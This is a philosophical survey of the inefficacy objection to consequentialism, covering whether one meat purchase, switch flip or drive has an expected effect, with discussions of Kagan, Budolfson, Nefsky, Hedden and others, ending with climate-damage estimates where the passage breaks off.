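Kagan also assumes that the butcher's response matches the threshold. If every 25 sales led to only 20 more chickens, the expected effect of a purchase would be 0.8 of a chicken. His conclusion could hold even if the mismatch were much larger. Hedden points out that an expected effect of 0.01 of a chicken would be enough if one chicken's suffering outweighs the net pleasure of eating a hundred, which he finds plausible. In his later paper, Norcross considers an expected effect of one twentieth of a chicken. A factory-farmed chicken lives for about six weeks, so this equals just over two days of suffering, and he thinks only a moral monster would put the pleasure of one meal above that.

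The argument fails in some imaginable triggering cases. Hedden describes infinitely many people who each have a switch. If only finitely many flip their switches, everyone goes to heaven, but if infinitely many do, everyone goes to hell. One person's flip can never turn a finite number of flips into an infinite one, so its expected harm is zero. Hedden doesn't think this threatens the argument in ordinary finite cases.

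### When the buyer knows too much

Kagan imagines a phone call from the New Haven Friends of Chicken Consumption, who prove to him that his butcher orders at multiples of 25 and that exactly 66 other people will buy chickens today. His purchase would bring the total to 67, so the butcher will order two crates whether or not he buys one. The expected harm of buying a chicken is now zero, and because he will enjoy the meal, the expected value is positive. Apart from side effects such as encouraging other people to eat chicken, the purchase is no longer wrong on consequentialist grounds.

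Kagan grants that some people will find this disappointing. But consequentialists object to acts because of their results, and he knows that this purchase will have no bad ones. Singer's argument also depended on his not knowing whether his own decision would take demand across a threshold. Norcross likewise accepts that someone who knows there is no chance at all of an effect has no reason to abstain for the animals' sake.

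If the Friends had instead said that 74 other people would buy chickens, Kagan would know that buying the 75th would condemn 25 more. Before the call, he has a 24 in 25 chance of learning that his purchase is harmless and a 1 in 25 chance of learning that it will affect 25 chickens, so its expected effect is one chicken. This fits Hedden's observation that more information usually lowers the expected effect of an act but raises it in the rare case where the act is at a threshold.

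But suppose the Friends ring all 67 buyers and truthfully tell each one that the other 66 will buy. None of them then has a consequentialist reason to stay away, yet if 18 stayed away, the butcher would order one crate instead of two. This is the original inefficacy problem again. Kagan's argument solves it for people who don't know where the thresholds are, but not for people who know they are far from one.

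Shoppers are very rarely so well informed. Norcross discusses a case from John Harris and Richard Galvin in which someone buys the last chicken sandwich at a Wendy's in Kingman, Arizona, seconds before it closes at 3 a.m. To be sure that her purchase makes no difference, she would have to know that it could not affect any later decision about how many chickens to raise, even by changing her own habits or someone else's. Voters often know more. Hedden notes that they can use opinion polls and the voting rule to estimate roughly how close they are to the threshold, and in a one-sided race this information can make the chance of casting the deciding vote tiny.

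## Supply-chain buffers and the expected effect of one meat purchase

Budolfson argues that slack in the meat supply chain, or the buffer, will almost certainly absorb the effect of one purchase. Shoppers know that shops and wholesalers stock more than they sell, so he thinks they are in a similar position to a voter who knows from polls that her vote is very unlikely to matter. If he is right, Kagan's example of a butcher with crates of 25 chickens is a poor model of the real trade, and the expected effect of buying a chicken is far below one chicken.

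### The T-shirt seller

In Budolfson's example, Richard prints paper T-shirts in his basement and sells them online. They cost almost nothing to make, and each month a neighbour buys the leftovers to burn in his stove. For years Richard has sold between 14,000 and 16,000 shirts a month, and he always prints 20,000. If he ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month.

So there is a threshold, and crossing it would add 5,000 shirts. A customer is pivotal only if Richard sells exactly 18,000 shirts to other people. Suppose her uncertainty about those sales follows a bell curve centred on 15,000, with a standard deviation of 500. Her chance of being pivotal is then about 1 in 80 billion, and the expected effect of her purchase is less than a ten-millionth of a shirt. For the expected effect to be one shirt, her chance would have to be 1 in 5,000. Real sales are more erratic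 than a bell curve, but no sensible estimate would come anywhere near that.

Budolfson uses the case to identify an invalid inference. Someone knows that n people acting in a certain way would together have an effect E, doesn't know how many people will act, and concludes that the expected effect of her own act is E/n. This doesn't follow, because she may know other things that make her chance of being pivotal much lower, as Richard's customer does. Adding a premise that she has no other relevant evidence would repair the inference, but Budolfson thinks that premise is nearly always false.

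Budolfson thinks the evidence about meat supports his view. Shops and wholesalers sell out-of-date meat to dog-food plants, much as Richard sells shirts to his neighbour. These buffers may be far smaller than Richard's, but Budolfson argues that their reliability matters more than their size. He also doubts that farmers respond to small price changes. Ranchers tend to raise as many cattle as their land and budget allow, and in bad times many feed the herd less. Nefsky has made a similar point about chicken farms.

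Budolfson compares buying meat to using electricity, and says that switching off a light has essentially no expected effect on power generation. This example may count against his argument, because a grid stores very little energy. Generation therefore has to match use almost exactly, and operators correct small imbalances as they build up.

Isaacs and colleagues discuss the philosopher Andrew Chignell's "Kantian Chicken Factory", a hypothetical restaurant chain that makes 20 sandwiches from each chicken and orders a million chickens a month. Its monthly sales have stayed between 19.9 and 20 million sandwiches for ten years. If sales fell below 19.9 million, the chain would order 5,000 fewer chickens, and it has similar thresholds every 100,000 sandwiches below that. Chignell thinks our world is very much like this.

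Isaacs and colleagues calculate that even after ten years of steady sales, buying 20 sandwiches, or one chicken's worth, has an expected effect of more than 0.08 of a chicken, because past sales don't guarantee that next month's will be steady too. If a chicken's suffering is more than 12 times as bad as the 20 sandwiches are good, buying them does more harm than good in expectation. Isaacs and colleagues grant that a steady record of a hundred years would make the example stronger.

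In *Act Consequentialism and Inefficacy*, Michaelson imagines two global chicken monopolies. Chicken Demon raises as many birds as it can, whatever people buy, because its owner enjoys tormenting them. Chicken Angel raises one bird for each order. A purchase therefore affects no chickens at Chicken Demon and exactly one at Chicken Angel. Michaelson suspects that the real industry is closer to Chicken Demon than it first appears, partly because of unmet demand for meat in the developing world.

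Michaelson also describes a butcher who orders another 25 chickens once he has sold 23, and whose sales to other customers match the roll of two twelve-sided dice. Three of the 144 possible rolls add up to 22, so a customer has a 1 in 48 chance of taking sales from 22 to 23, and the expected effect of her purchase is 25/48, or just over half a chicken. Michaelson instead says that the expected effect is far less than one chicken, because middling totals are the most common and a customer would very rarely take sales to 23. Uneven sales aren't enough to make Budolfson's case, which requires sales to stay well away from the threshold, as Richard's do.

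### What a buffer tells the buyer

McMullen and Halteman, an economist and a philosopher, reply in *Against Inefficacy Objections* (2018) that a shopper can't tell from the existence of buffers how near she is to a threshold. Some buffers have to run down before anyone reorders. An egg producer might refill a warehouse only when it is almost empty, which makes the warehouse a very large version of Kagan's crate. Other waste stays the same whether demand is high or low, because preventing it would cost more than it saves. A bin full of out-of-date chicken might even mean that the shop has ordered too much and is about to cut its order.

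They also give economic reasons to expect producers to respond. Profit margins in farming and food retail are low, so a firm that regularly sold surplus chickens for dog food would soon be in trouble. Modern checkouts record every sale and reorder automatically, so large distributors can see how fast chickens are selling across their network.

McMullen and Halteman agree that most farmers carry on as before when the price dips. But in a competitive industry some farmers are always close to leaving the business, and a slightly lower price or a longer wait for the next flock can make one of them quit. Chicken growers often have heavy debts and short contracts, so this can happen within six months to a year.

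They also estimate the size of a threshold. A large grower raises about 329,000 chickens a year, or roughly 900 a day. If the smallest change a distributor can make is to delay one delivery of birds by a day, a buyer has about a 1 in 900 chance of affecting about 900 chickens. The threshold size comes from industry figures, but the 1 in 900 chance assumes that the buyer is as likely to be at a threshold as anywhere else, which Budolfson denies.

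McMullen and Halteman add that a purchase can matter even if it has no immediate effect. If someone doesn't buy a chicken, the shop has one more in stock, which may affect its next order or the one after. Votes don't carry over to the next election in this way. The argument is stronger for a frozen chicken than for a fresh one that the shop will soon throw away.

They also answer Ted Warfield, who argues that the economy is too complex for simple causal stories, since even paying a phone bill sends some money to factory farms. They estimate that paying a $100 phone bill leads to about 1.6 cents of extra spending on meat and eggs, which is trivial compared with spending the $100 on chicken.

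Hedden argues that buffers move thresholds further apart, but that shoppers still don't know where the thresholds are. Kagan had already allowed for thresholds that are far apart, because a rarer change can also be larger. Richard's customer has almost no chance of making a difference because she knows both his usual sales and the number that would make him print more, whereas shoppers don't know these things about chicken. Hedden thinks that even industry experts couldn't say roughly where the thresholds are, especially for effects over many years.

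He also thinks Budolfson's ranchers show only that a purchase is unlikely to have large effects in the short term. They may raise as many cattle as their budgets allow, but a bad year leaves them with smaller budgets for the next one. Some may leave the business or switch to raising sheep for wool.

In a footnote, Hedden raises a possible reply for Budolfson. A buyer who knows neither the sales nor the thresholds might still have reason to think they are far apart, because the seller planned it that way. Hedden doubts that this happens in farming, where many producers work independently and none controls the total.

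### A million extra chickens

Isaacs and colleagues begin with large numbers of purchases, where the evidence is better. Producers clearly respond to large changes in demand. When restaurant sales collapsed early in the COVID-19 pandemic, one American chicken processor smashed 750,000 unhatched eggs a week.

A million extra purchases lead to fewer than a million extra chickens, because they push up the price and some other people buy less. Economists use a *cumulative elasticity* to estimate how much of a change in demand is left after such adjustments. In a 2011 book, F. Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk put it at 0.76 for chicken. If people across the United States bought a million more chickens than usual in a week, farms would therefore raise about 760,000 more. Their figures for other animal products range from 0.56 to 0.91, according to *Ethical Veganism and Free Riding* (Barrett and Raskoff,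 2023).

Suppose that when the price falls by 1%, producers cut output by s percent and consumers buy d percent more. If demand drops by 1% at the old price, the price has to fall by 1/(s + d) percent before supply and demand match again, so output falls by s/(s + d) percent. For example, if s is 2.2 and d is 0.7, output falls by about 0.76%.

If producers respond very strongly to price, s is much larger than d and the ratio is close to 1. McMullen and Halteman expect this in the long run, because farmers can leave the industry and put their land and equipment to other uses.

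Other estimates are lower. A forum discussion, *What is the current best estimate of the cumulative elasticity of chicken?*, mentions an older range of 0.06 to 0.7, from a report that Animal Charity Evaluators had published but no longer considered up to its standards. One contributor points out that single-product estimates may be too low for someone who gives up all animal products, because people switch from beef and pork to chicken when only chicken gets cheaper, but have less reason to when all meat does. Another notes that lower demand for chicken may also make animal feed cheaper, and so increase the production of other meat.

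### From a million purchases to one

Even if a million purchases have a large effect, a single purchase might have almost none. Isaacs and colleagues give two arguments against this possibility.

In the parity argument, the million purchases are added one at a time. If together they lead to 760,000 extra chickens, each adds 0.76 of a chicken on average. One purchase could add much less than that only if some of the others added more. The argument therefore needs the premise, which Isaacs and colleagues call Parity, that an ordinary purchase isn't dramatically less effective than the others would be. If it is at least half as effective as any of them, for instance, its expected effect is at least 0.38 of a chicken.

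Parity fails in Chignell's restaurant chain. If sales are near the middle of the usual range, one more sandwich almost certainly changes nothing, but it could easily matter if people had already bought 50,000 extra. Isaacs and colleagues reply that the real market isn't a single chain, and that a million extra purchases spread across the country would hardly change the situation in any one shop. They put the increase at fewer than three sales per supermarket. Their other figures suggest five or more, since they say the average supermarket sells over a thousand chickens a week and a million is about half a percent of national consumption. Either way, a few extra sales per supermarket seem unlikely to make the next purchase far more effective.

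Parity allows for exceptions, though not every purchase can be much less effective than the rest. For example, someone who works at a small shop might know its ordering policy and sales well enough to be nearly sure that buying a pack of chicken there will change nothing.

The uncertainty argument doesn't need Parity. Isaacs and colleagues start with a simple case in which every total between 9 and 10 billion chickens is equally likely. In that case, the expected effect of one purchase equals the average effect across the range, even if production rises in a few large jumps. They then extend the result to more realistic probabilities.

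Suppose a shopper's uncertainty about annual US chicken consumption follows a bell curve centred on 9.6 billion birds, with a standard deviation of 10 million. She is then about 95% confident that the total will be between 9.58 and 9.62 billion, which is much more precise than most people could be. Isaacs and colleagues use *tightness*, t, to measure how concentrated her probabilities are. For a bell curve, t is the probability that the total falls within a range of a given width, N, centred on the peak. If N is one million, t is 0.04.

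They prove that the expected effect of one purchase, E₁, has a lower bound:

E₁ ≥ E_N/N − b × t.

E_N is the expected effect of N purchases, so E_N/N is 0.76. The number b is a limit on how strongly production can respond. Isaacs and colleagues set it at 2, which means that a million extra purchases never lead to more than two million extra chickens. They also assume that more purchases never lead to fewer chickens. The expected effect of one purchase is then at least

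0.76 − 2 × 0.04 = 0.68 of a chicken.

The proof averages over the possible totals, as in the simple case. The tightness limits how unequal the probabilities of nearby totals can be, and b limits how much that inequality can affect the result.

The result depends on how much the shopper knows. If the standard deviation were 2 million chickens, the tightness would be about 0.197 and the lower bound would drop to 0.37. At 1 million, the bound would drop to roughly zero, so the theorem would no longer guarantee any effect. But a standard deviation that small would mean she was 95% confident that she knew the total of 9.6 billion chickens to within about 2 million.

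Chignell's example requires similarly precise knowledge. The chain in it would change its order only if it sold fewer than 995,000 or more than a million chickens' worth of sandwiches. Isaacs and colleagues calculate that the expected effect would be below 0.001 only if the customer were more than 99% confident that sales would be between 996,000 and 999,000.

### Waste and lost signals

Isaacs and colleagues use two imaginary grocery stores to show that waste need not make a purchase less effective. Frugalmart orders exactly as many chickens as it expects to sell next month. ProdigalCo orders a thousand more than that and sells or throws away the leftovers. If either store expects to sell one more chicken, it orders one more, so a purchase at ProdigalCo affects just as many chickens as one at Frugalmart.

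Budolfson worries that factory farmers could deliberately raise and waste more animals, making it harmless, on consequentialist grounds, to buy their products. But if they behaved like ProdigalCo, the extra waste would not make a purchase harmless. To make it harmless, they would have to stop responding to small changes in sales, which is different from wasting meat.

Budolfson also argues that news of a purchase will get lost along a long supply chain. To test this, Isaacs and colleagues suppose that shops send changes in their orders to wholesalers by carrier pigeon, and that only 10% of the pigeons arrive. The wholesalers pass the news on to farms by skywriting, which also works 10% of the time. Only 1% of changes would reach a farm, so the expected effect of one purchase would fall to a hundredth. But the expected effect of a million purchases would fall by the same factor. If a million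 purchases lead to 760,000 extra chickens, the supply chain can't be losing 99% of the information.

The pigeon example answers the claim that messages get lost, but it doesn't fully answer the argument from buffers. A pigeon is as likely to lose a large order as a small one, whereas a buffer might absorb a small change and let a large one through. Ruling out that possibility requires the parity or uncertainty argument.

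Isaacs and colleagues agree with the common intuition that the staff behind the meat counter would almost certainly do nothing differently if one customer stayed at home. But a purchase can have a significant *expected* effect even if it is unlikely to have a significant actual effect. If a purchase keeps a struggling farm open for one more day, up to 40,000 birds may spend another day suffering. Intuition is a poor guide to whether the chance of this is one in thousands or one in billions, and psychologists have found that people often round small probabilities down to zero.

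### Shops that forecast their sales

Barrett and Raskoff defend Budolfson's objection by developing the possibility in Hedden's footnote. In their example, a store sells about 9,750 chickens a month and orders 10,000. It orders in batches of 500 and will cut its order to 9,500 only if sales fall below 9,500. In normal months it sells between 9,600 and 9,900. But there is a 1% chance of a shock that makes every level of sales equally likely, in which case a customer who stays away has a 1 in 500 chance of causing the cut. Her overall chance is 1 in 50,000, and the expected effect is 500/50,000, or 0.01 of a chicken.

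The customer doesn't need to know any of these figures. If the store bases its order on a forecast that is usually about right, its sales will usually be far from any number that would make it change its plans. Barrett and Raskoff think real stores behave like this, because empty shelves drive customers away. They cite estimates that American grocery stores throw away at least 4.5% of their fresh meat, and that 13% of meat in North America and Oceania is wasted between farm and consumer. ProdigalCo shows that these waste figures don't prove much by themselves, but forecasting is a more serious problem.

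Sales forecasting is a problem for the uncertainty argument in particular. Isaacs and colleagues assume that the number of chickens people buy is statistically independent of how production would respond to different levels of sales. They admit in a footnote that this assumption can fail. Suppose a very reliable predictor studies your social media history, then produces two chickens if you are going to buy one and one chicken if you aren't. The chickens exist before you decide, so your purchase has practically no effect. A store with a good forecast also predicts what people will buy, though less reliably.

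The parity argument is stronger here. If every American store were like Barrett and Raskoff's, a half-percent drop in demand would reduce each store's sales by about 49 chickens a month. Even in its slowest normal month, each store would sell about 9,550 chickens, so it wouldn't change its order. But half a percent of national consumption is about a million chickens a week. If most stores were like this one, a million fewer purchases would have very little effect, and the elasticity of 0.76 couldn't hold for a change of that size.

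Barrett and Raskoff could accept this, because they say the elasticity applies only to sufficiently large numbers. They also quote Norwood's view that the expected effects of a single purchase are, for practical purposes, impossible to determine. Isaacs and colleagues find it implausible that a change of a million chickens a week is too small for economists' methods. The estimate alone can't settle the disagreement, since economic models usually assume that production responds smoothly to demand.

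Isaacs and colleagues seem to have the better case. A store that ignored 49 missing sales every month would be wasting money in a business with thin margins. Stores also can't stay far from their thresholds forever, because chicken consumption has been rising for decades. The store selling 9,750 chickens will eventually have to order more, and losing a regular customer delays that order slightly. The case for an effect is therefore stronger for a lasting change of diet than for one dinner.

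Still, 0.68 is more precise than the evidence supports, and Isaacs and colleagues say not to take it literally. They point out that if the true figure were 0.25, it would be like cutting a chicken's 40 days on a factory farm to 10, which they don't think would justify buying it. By the same reasoning, Barrett and Raskoff's 0.01 of a chicken amounts to nearly ten hours on the farm. Schwarz (2025), in *The inefficacy objection and new ethical veganism*, suggests that replies to the objection may better support a more modest claim, that being vegan is morally good but not necessarily obligatory. A small expected effect could be easier to reconcile with that claim than with a strict duty.

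### When the expected effect is close to the average

Suppose a supplier produces another 1,000 chickens every time sales rise by 1,000, so that each purchase adds one chicken on average. If a buyer's uncertainty about total sales follows a bell curve, the expected effect of her purchase depends on the curve's width and centre.

| Standard deviation of total sales | Expected effect if her best guess is midway between thresholds | Expected effect if her best guess is exactly at a threshold |
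|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.00003 chickens | 4.0 chickens |
| 250 | 0.43 chickens | 1.6 chickens |
| 500 | 0.99 chickens | 1.01 chickens |

With a standard deviation of 100, she knows roughly how close total sales are to a threshold, so the expected harm of her purchase is either almost zero or about four times the average. With a standard deviation of 500, half the distance between thresholds, her best guess about the total hardly changes the expected harm. In general, the expected effect approaches the average effect when uncertainty about the total is large compared with the distance between thresholds. This holds for anything with thresholds of this kind, including work on AI safety if it has them.

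A buyer who knew the exact sales figure but had no idea where the thresholds were would also have an expected effect of about one chicken. This estimate requires her to be unsure how far sales are from a threshold, and a store with a reliable forecast can keep that distance large even if she knows neither number.

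## Harms built from differences too small to notice

Kagan's expected-value argument works only if some acts make a difference, as when a purchase leads the butcher to order another crate. But on the torture machine, where a thousand people each control a switch, flipping a single switch may never change how much pain the victim feels. The expected harm of flipping one is then zero, and the expected value is positive if the person who flips it gets any pleasure from doing so.

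The machine comes from Parfit's Harmless Torturers case. In his version, each of a thousand torturers used to torture one victim by turning up a machine a thousand times. Now each torturer presses a button that turns up all thousand machines by one notch. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse.

Parfit thought that an act could make someone's pain worse by an amount too small to notice. Kagan accepts that some harms might work like this, because there may be more to a good life than how it feels. But he thinks pain is bad because of how it feels, so he finds it hard to believe that it could get worse without feeling worse. An extra switch raises the current and may make the victim's neurons fire faster, but neither matters in itself. Kagan therefore argues that cases like this are impossible.

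### Kagan's reductio

His argument is a reductio, which assumes a claim in order to derive a contradiction from it. In state 0 no switches are on, in state 1 one switch is on, and so on.

1. In state 0 the victim feels no pain, so if someone asks him "Are you in pain?" he answers "no".
2. Suppose that no state feels any different from the one before it.
3. Then he must also answer "no" in state 1, since a different answer would show that he felt something different.
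4. By the same reasoning he must answer "no" in state 2, in state 3, and all the way up to state 1,000.
5. But in state 1,000 he is in agony, and he answers "yes".

So the supposition in step 2 is false, and at least one switch changes how the victim feels. Kagan concludes that all the cases he discusses, including the torture machine, are triggering cases.

He doesn't think any single switch takes the victim from comfort to pain. The victim might say "no" confidently at first and then with some hesitation. Later he might report mild discomfort ten times out of a hundred in one state and eleven times in the next. Two neighbouring states, such as 66 and 67, could also seem identical when he compares them directly, even though state 66 seems just like state 0 and state 67 doesn't.

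If Kagan is right, the expected-value argument works again. Let P(n) be the amount of pain the victim feels with n switches on. Someone who thinks that every number of other people from 0 to 999 is equally likely to flip their switches can average the effect of her own switch over all these possibilities. When she adds up the differences P(n + 1) − P(n), everything cancels except the first and last states, so the expected effect is

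(P(1,000) − P(0))/1,000,

or a thousandth of the agony. She doesn't need to know which switches make a difference.

### Nefsky's reply and the sorites paradox

Nefsky replied to Kagan in 2011, and Gunnemyr (2021) reconstructs her reply in detail in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*. Nefsky first objects that the victim's answers may not match his feelings exactly. His pain rises in very fine steps but he can only say "yes" or "no", so his answer could change between two states that feel the same. Hedden adds that something other than pain, such as tissue damage, might affect what he says.

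The argument also works without the victim's answers. He is in no pain in state 0, and if he is in no pain in one state, he is in no pain in the next. It follows that he is in no pain in state 1,000, which is absurd. But Nefsky points out that this is a version of the sorites paradox, an ancient puzzle about words with blurred boundaries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) gives the example of a heap of wheat. One grain doesn't make a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn a non-heap into a heap, so it seems to follow that no number of grains makes a heap.

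Philosophers disagree about where this reasoning goes wrong. Some think there is an exact number of grains at which a heap begins, but others reject the logic or even deny that there are heaps. Nefsky argues that Kagan assumes one solution to the paradox without defending it. There may be no precise fact about which switch starts the pain, just as there may be none about which lost hair makes a man bald. She doesn't prove Kagan's conclusion false, but she thinks cases without triggers look possible and that he hasn't shown otherwise.

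Gunnemyr asks what the leading theories of vagueness imply about the machine. According to the epistemic view, the victim starts to be in pain at one exact switch, but nobody can know which. Three-valued logic adds "indefinite" to true and false, so there must be one switch at which "he is in pain" stops being false and another at which it becomes true. Supervaluationists say that a vague statement is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its words precise. Each way of making "in pain" precise puts the boundary at some switch, though not always the same one. So it is true that some switch makes the difference, but it isn't true of any particular switch that it does.

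So all three theories imply a boundary, as Kagan's argument requires. But in *Making a vague difference* (2024), Gunnemyr argues that the boundary may lie in the meaning of the word "pain" and not in what the victim feels. A child may go from "not tall" to "tall" by growing a hundredth of a millimetre, but nothing important happens to her at that moment. If only perceptible differences matter morally, crossing the line into "pain" might not matter either.

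The philosopher Theron Pummer suggests in *Vagueness and Making a Difference* that we could condemn the torturers even if there is no fact about whether one switch makes things worse. He imagines a choice between two procedures. The first will leave you as well off as you are now. With the second, it is indeterminate whether you will be equally well off or will suffer horribly for decades and then die. Surely you have a reason to avoid the second procedure, so indeterminacy can be a reason not to act. Pummer admits that someone could reply that it is indeterminate whether you have a reason. His example also involves decades of suffering, whereas one switch could make only a very slight difference, so the reason not to flip it might be weak.

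### Can pain get worse without seeming worse?

In *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), Richard Yetter Chappell argues that Nefsky confuses vagueness with harm that comes in degrees. She had suggested that Kagan's overfished lake might have no trigger, because no sharp line separates a fish population that can replenish itself from one that can't. Chappell replies that the number of offspring the fish will have is precise, even if the word "healthy" is vague. What matters is how well the population does, and each fish caught, or every few, makes that slightly worse. Similarly, he thinks how much something hurts is a matter of degree, even if the term "in pain" is vague.

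A commenter objected that what matters is whether the victim is *noticeably* in more pain. Chappell answered that someone very bad at introspection could be in significantly more pain and still give the same reports. Hedden makes a similar point about animals, some of which may feel many levels of pain but be unable to make any judgments about them. Such an animal couldn't distinguish any two pains, but agony would still be worse for it than a twinge.

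These examples show that a difference in pain can matter even if the person or animal feeling it can't detect it. They don't show that each switch on the machine causes such a difference, but the expected-value argument needs only some switches to do so. Not everyone has accepted that people can be wrong about their own pain in this way. Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, listed Parfit's use of the idea among his mistakes.

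Nefsky also describes a meter that shows only whole kilovolts. Someone raises the voltage a billionth of a volt at a time, and somewhere near one kilovolt the display changes from 0 to 1. The exact moment probably depends on some small fluctuation in the meter, so it would be wrong to say that the last increase made the difference. Chappell agrees, but argues that given the fluctuation that actually occurred, there must be some lowest voltage at which the display would have changed, so one of the earlier increases was necessary. Kagan made a similar point in his correction about the butcher, that a buyer can be pivotal without being the 25th in the queue.

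Spiekermann, by contrast, thinks there can be cases in which no single act changes what the victim feels. In *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects* (2014), he points out that "feels the same as" may not be transitive. A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds between A and B and between B and C, it also holds between A and C. "Taller than" is transitive, but "looks the same as" is not, since two shades of green can each look the same as a third and still look different from each other. At some point the victim might truthfully say that his state feels just like the previous one, but that he is now in pain and wasn't before.

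Spiekermann therefore looks at the combined effects of acts. Suppose the victim never feels the effect of flipping one extra switch but always feels the effect of flipping two. Each switch then belongs to many pairs whose combined effect he can feel. Spiekermann says that someone who flips a switch contributes to expected harm if there is some chance that the other person in such a pair will flip hers and some chance that she won't. But if the other 999 people have already flipped theirs, that uncertainty is gone, and Spiekermann thinks it is permissible to flip the last one.

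Parfit would have condemned the last torturer too. He held that an act which harms nobody can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. Spiekermann reports that Bart Gruzalski and Michael Otsuka both objected that Parfit has to identify which set of acts would do the least harm, and can't do this if adding or removing one act never makes a difference. Spiekermann avoids the objection, but his own test has the same gap as Kagan's argument. If every torturer is certain that the other 999 will flip their switches, then by his test none of them acts wrongly.

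Even if each switch does some harm, it might be too little to matter. Nefsky later imagined a single victim whose pain rises by a fifth of a barely perceptible amount with each switch, while each torturer gets a back massage for taking part. Consequentialists, it seems, would have to approve of flipping the switches. In *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), Chappell replies that the answer depends on how long the pain lasts and how much extra weight we give to people who are badly off. He adds that if each massage outweighs a fifth of a barely perceptible increase in pain, then a thousand massages outweigh two hundred such increases, so the torturers would gain more in total than the victim loses. This may be a good reason to doubt that many small pleasures can justify one person's agony, but consequentialists would face the same problem if a single torturer flipped all the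 switches to provide the massages.

### Hedden's two steps

Hedden accepts much of Nefsky's criticism of Kagan, but he thinks there is a simpler argument that doesn't depend on what the victim says or can detect. He argues that "exactly as painful as" is an equivalence relation, and therefore transitive. If each state were exactly as painful as the next, state 0 would be exactly as painful as state 1,000. It isn't, so at least two neighbouring states must differ in how painful they are.

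Two neighbouring states of the machine may differ very slightly in how painful they are, just as a pile with one more grain is very slightly larger. The case therefore isn't just another version of the sorites paradox, where it is hard to believe that one grain could turn something into a heap. If Hedden is right, the relation that Spiekermann describes is "can't be told apart from" rather than "exactly as painful as".

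The argument also applies to things other than pain. Nefsky imagined two poor communities with an equal claim to a large supply of water, and said that giving one a few drops more would not make the division less fair. But if moving one drop never changed how fair the division was, giving all the water to one community would be as fair as dividing it equally.

A similar argument applies to Drops of Water. If all the pints together relieve the men's thirst, some of them must make a difference. If a person thinks every number of other people is equally likely to pour, she can therefore expect her pint to do a ten-thousandth of the total good. Since there are ten thousand men, this is as much good as giving a whole pint to one of them.

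Hedden's second step is less favourable to Kagan. Some philosophers think that two things can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they aren't exactly equal. If so, two neighbouring outcomes might not be exactly equal even though neither is better. Suppose you think a job in philosophy is neither better nor worse than a job in journalism. If they were exactly equal, an extra $100 a year would make the philosophy job better than the journalism job. It probably wouldn't, so the two jobs seem to be on a par.

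Hedden adds parity to the torture machine. Each switch makes the pain more intense, but also changes it from throbbing to burning or back. With no switches on, the victim feels throbbing pain of intensity 1. One switch gives him burning pain of intensity 2, two give him throbbing pain of intensity 3, and so on. Suppose that a burning pain is on a par with a throbbing pain one unit stronger or weaker. No switch then makes the outcome worse, yet all the switches together make it far worse. This is a collective harm without a trigger, unlike the original machine, where only the intensity of the pain changes.

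Hedden uses a decision rule called Prospectism to condemn flipping a switch in the new case. Each consistent way of replacing "on a par" with "better", "worse" or "equal", while leaving the other comparisons unchanged, gives a complete ranking. An act is permissible only if, on at least one of these complete rankings, no alternative has a higher expected value.

Suppose that there are just three switches, and you think it equally likely that zero, one or two other people will flip theirs. If you leave yours alone, there is a one in three chance each that zero, one or two switches will be on. If you flip it, there is a one in three chance each of one, two or three. One and two are equally likely either way, so you can ignore them. Flipping your switch simply replaces a one in three chance of the best outcome with a one in three chance of the worst. Every complete ranking puts zero switches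 above three, so flipping is wrong. With n switches, it lowers the expected value by

(V(0) − V(n))/n,

where V(k) is the value of the outcome with k switches on.

Prospectism oddly forbids flipping your switch even though you know for certain that doing so won't make things worse. Miriam Schoenfield has defended a rival principle that would permit flipping for that reason, and Hedden doesn't claim to have settled the dispute. His result also depends on you not knowing what others will do. If you knew that exactly one other person would flip a switch, you would be choosing between burning pain of intensity 2 and throbbing pain of intensity 3, and Prospectism would permit either. If you had some evidence about what others would do, the answer would depend on how strong that evidence was and how much parity there was between the outcomes.

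### Which real harms are like this?

Meat and elections are triggering cases, and overfishing probably is too. The torture machine is a better model for harms to how things look or feel, such as haze from thousands of chimneys, traffic noise, or a lawn slowly worn away by people taking a short cut. One more particle or footstep may make no noticeable difference, but if Hedden is right, some particles and footsteps make the view very slightly worse.

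Climate change causes some harms that have a trigger, such as a flood that bursts a seawall, and others that come in degrees, such as the discomfort of a hot night. Hedden suggests that there may also be parity, because a small increase in emissions can leave some people better off and others worse off, and can even affect who is born. Spiekermann thinks emissions are a poor example of imperceptible harm, because the same person usually drives many times and those drives together may have a noticeable effect.

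None of these philosophers applies the argument to AI catastrophe. Extinction is all or nothing, but a permanent loss of humanity's prospects could come in degrees, and it may be vague how large a loss would count as a catastrophe. By Chappell's reasoning, this vagueness shouldn't matter much, because someone who makes the loss slightly smaller has done some good whether or not it still counts as a catastrophe.

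## How much damage one person's lifetime emissions do

Economists and climate scientists give widely different estimates of the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide, but their central estimates are above zero. Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong, by contrast, suggested that the expected harm of a Sunday drive might be zero.

The newest dollar estimates are from Marshall Burke and colleagues, who published them in *Nature* in March 2026. They estimate that a tonne emitted in 1990 did $180 of damage worldwide by 2020 and will do another $1,840 by 2100, according to Science Media Centre Spain (2026). An average American emits about 1,276 tonnes in a lifetime, which would do about $2.6 million of damage at that rate. This is probably too high for someone alive today, because a tonne emitted after 1990 has less time to do damage before 2100.

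Other recent estimates of the *social cost of carbon*, the damage from one extra tonne, are much lower than Burke's. Researchers at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography put it at $97.20, as Jacobo (2026) reports in *Damage to the ocean nearly doubles economic cost of climate change*. UC Davis' *The High Cost of Carbon* gives just over $280. At these rates, an American's lifetime emissions do about $124,000 and $357,000 of damage, respectively. Burke's figures are higher partly because they include the slower economic growth that can follow a very hot year. According to Stanford University's *Past greenhouse gas emissions will cost global economy trillions* (2026), counting such delayed effects nearly quintupled the estimated damage from the oil company Saudi Aramco's emissions.

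Counting deaths avoids having to put a price on a life or discount the future. *Even Small Companies Can Save Lives by Reducing Emissions* (Baldassare, Lute and colleagues, 2025) modelled the cuts that 3,084 companies had pledged and found that they would prevent 4.4 million temperature-related deaths by 2100. Even some companies that emit less than 1,000 tonnes a year could each save at least one life. If such a company stopped emitting immediately, it would avoid at most about 26,000 tonnes between 2024 and 2049. On these figures, 26,000 tonnes are enough to cause a death, and an average American's lifetime emissions cause at least 0.05 deaths.

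### From tonnes to deaths

Estimates like these multiply three quantities:

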